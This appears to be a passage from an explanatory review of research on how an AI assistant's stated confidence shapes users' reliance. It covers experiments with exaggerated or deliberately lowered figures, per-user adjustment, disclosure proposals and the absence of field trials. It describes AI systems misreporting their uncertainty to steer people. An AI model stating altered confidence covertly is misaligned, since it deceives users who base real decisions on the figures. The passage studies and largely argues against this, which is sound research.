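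With the original confidence figures, people's accuracy rose from 64–73% before the advice to 74–77% after it, depending on the task. They would have got about 80% right by copying the advice every time, so they were using it too little. The researchers fitted a model of when people change their answers and by how much, and used it to choose a scale that exaggerated the confidence figures without changing which answer the advice favoured. They report that this scale improved people's final answers, measured by both accuracy and confidence, in tests across all four tasks.

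Participants knew how accurate the advice was overall, but they couldn't discover the exaggeration because they received no feedback on individual questions. Regular users could sometimes discover it from experience. People in the dot experiment corrected for an overconfident system within 50 rounds, and once users make that correction, exaggeration no longer persuades them. Until then, exaggeration also turns some ordinary errors into the kind of confident mistakes that lowered bets in the betting game.

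Exaggeration also can't suit all users. Suppose most users read every figure as 10 points lower than it is. Showing "90%" for answers that are right 80% of the time would give them the correct belief. But a user who takes the figure at face value and has a threshold of 85% would act on these answers and lose 0.05 per answer on the common scale.

### Adjusting the number to the user

Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the AI's stated confidence to each person, such as by showing lower figures to overconfident users. The assistant would have to know how confident and how accurate each user is, which is hard to learn from ordinary conversation. Changing the adjustment as the user improves would also make it harder for her to learn how often the AI is right at each stated confidence. If "80%" is sometimes the AI's actual confidence and sometimes a lowered "90%", a user who can't tell which loses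 information that the unadjusted figure would have given her.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and write that it isn't suitable for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes disclosure to address the same concern. It says that its result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and that the calibrated probability should remain available and accurately described, with any figure altered for teaching kept separate and openly labelled.

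This would protect a user like the engraver, who could base his decisions on the calibrated figure. But it might also weaken the lesson, because a user who knew the conservative probabilities were too low could adjust them upwards in her head, and the example of caution might then affect her less. If the drift is mostly unconscious imitation, as Li and colleagues think it may be, it could persist despite the warning. The experiment can't show which would happen because no group received a warning. Participants knew that the classifier was about 94% accurate, but the published instructions don't mention that the conservative probabilities understated this.

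Telling people how accurate their own judgments are may provide some of the benefit of altering the model's figures. In the income experiment, feedback on people's own predictions reduced the drift. In the experiment with exaggerated advice, people knew how accurate the advice was but not how accurate they were themselves, and they needed both to decide how far to rely on it. For an assistant whose users make real decisions, the evidence so far favours giving unaltered figures along with information about the users' own accuracy. The case for altered figures is stronger in a training exercise, where nobody acts on them.

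### No field trials yet

None of these experiments followed people who used a deployed assistant that states its confidence. Each took place in a single online session, and the longest, the blood cell experiment, averaged less than an hour. Dhuliawala and colleagues call for large studies of live systems, and point out that people often use such systems in bursts, with gaps that might soften their reaction to a mistake.

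Poelitz and colleagues came somewhat closer to real use by using recordings of people and an AI system solving a puzzle together, but their 210 participants only judged single moves and didn't work with the system. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves. This fell to 36% when the researchers added a precise description of each chosen piece and used the correct solutions to add hedges to the wrong moves. When they instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, participants followed the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Regular users might learn to ignore such hedges, but the study couldn't test this because participants made only one-off judgements.

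A field trial could randomly assign users to an assistant with or without stated confidence and follow their decisions for several months. Conversation logs wouldn't be enough, because they rarely show whether an answer was right. Programming would be a good place to start, because users often run the code and soon find out whether it works. The results might not apply to work where mistakes can go unnoticed for years, such as engraving a date.
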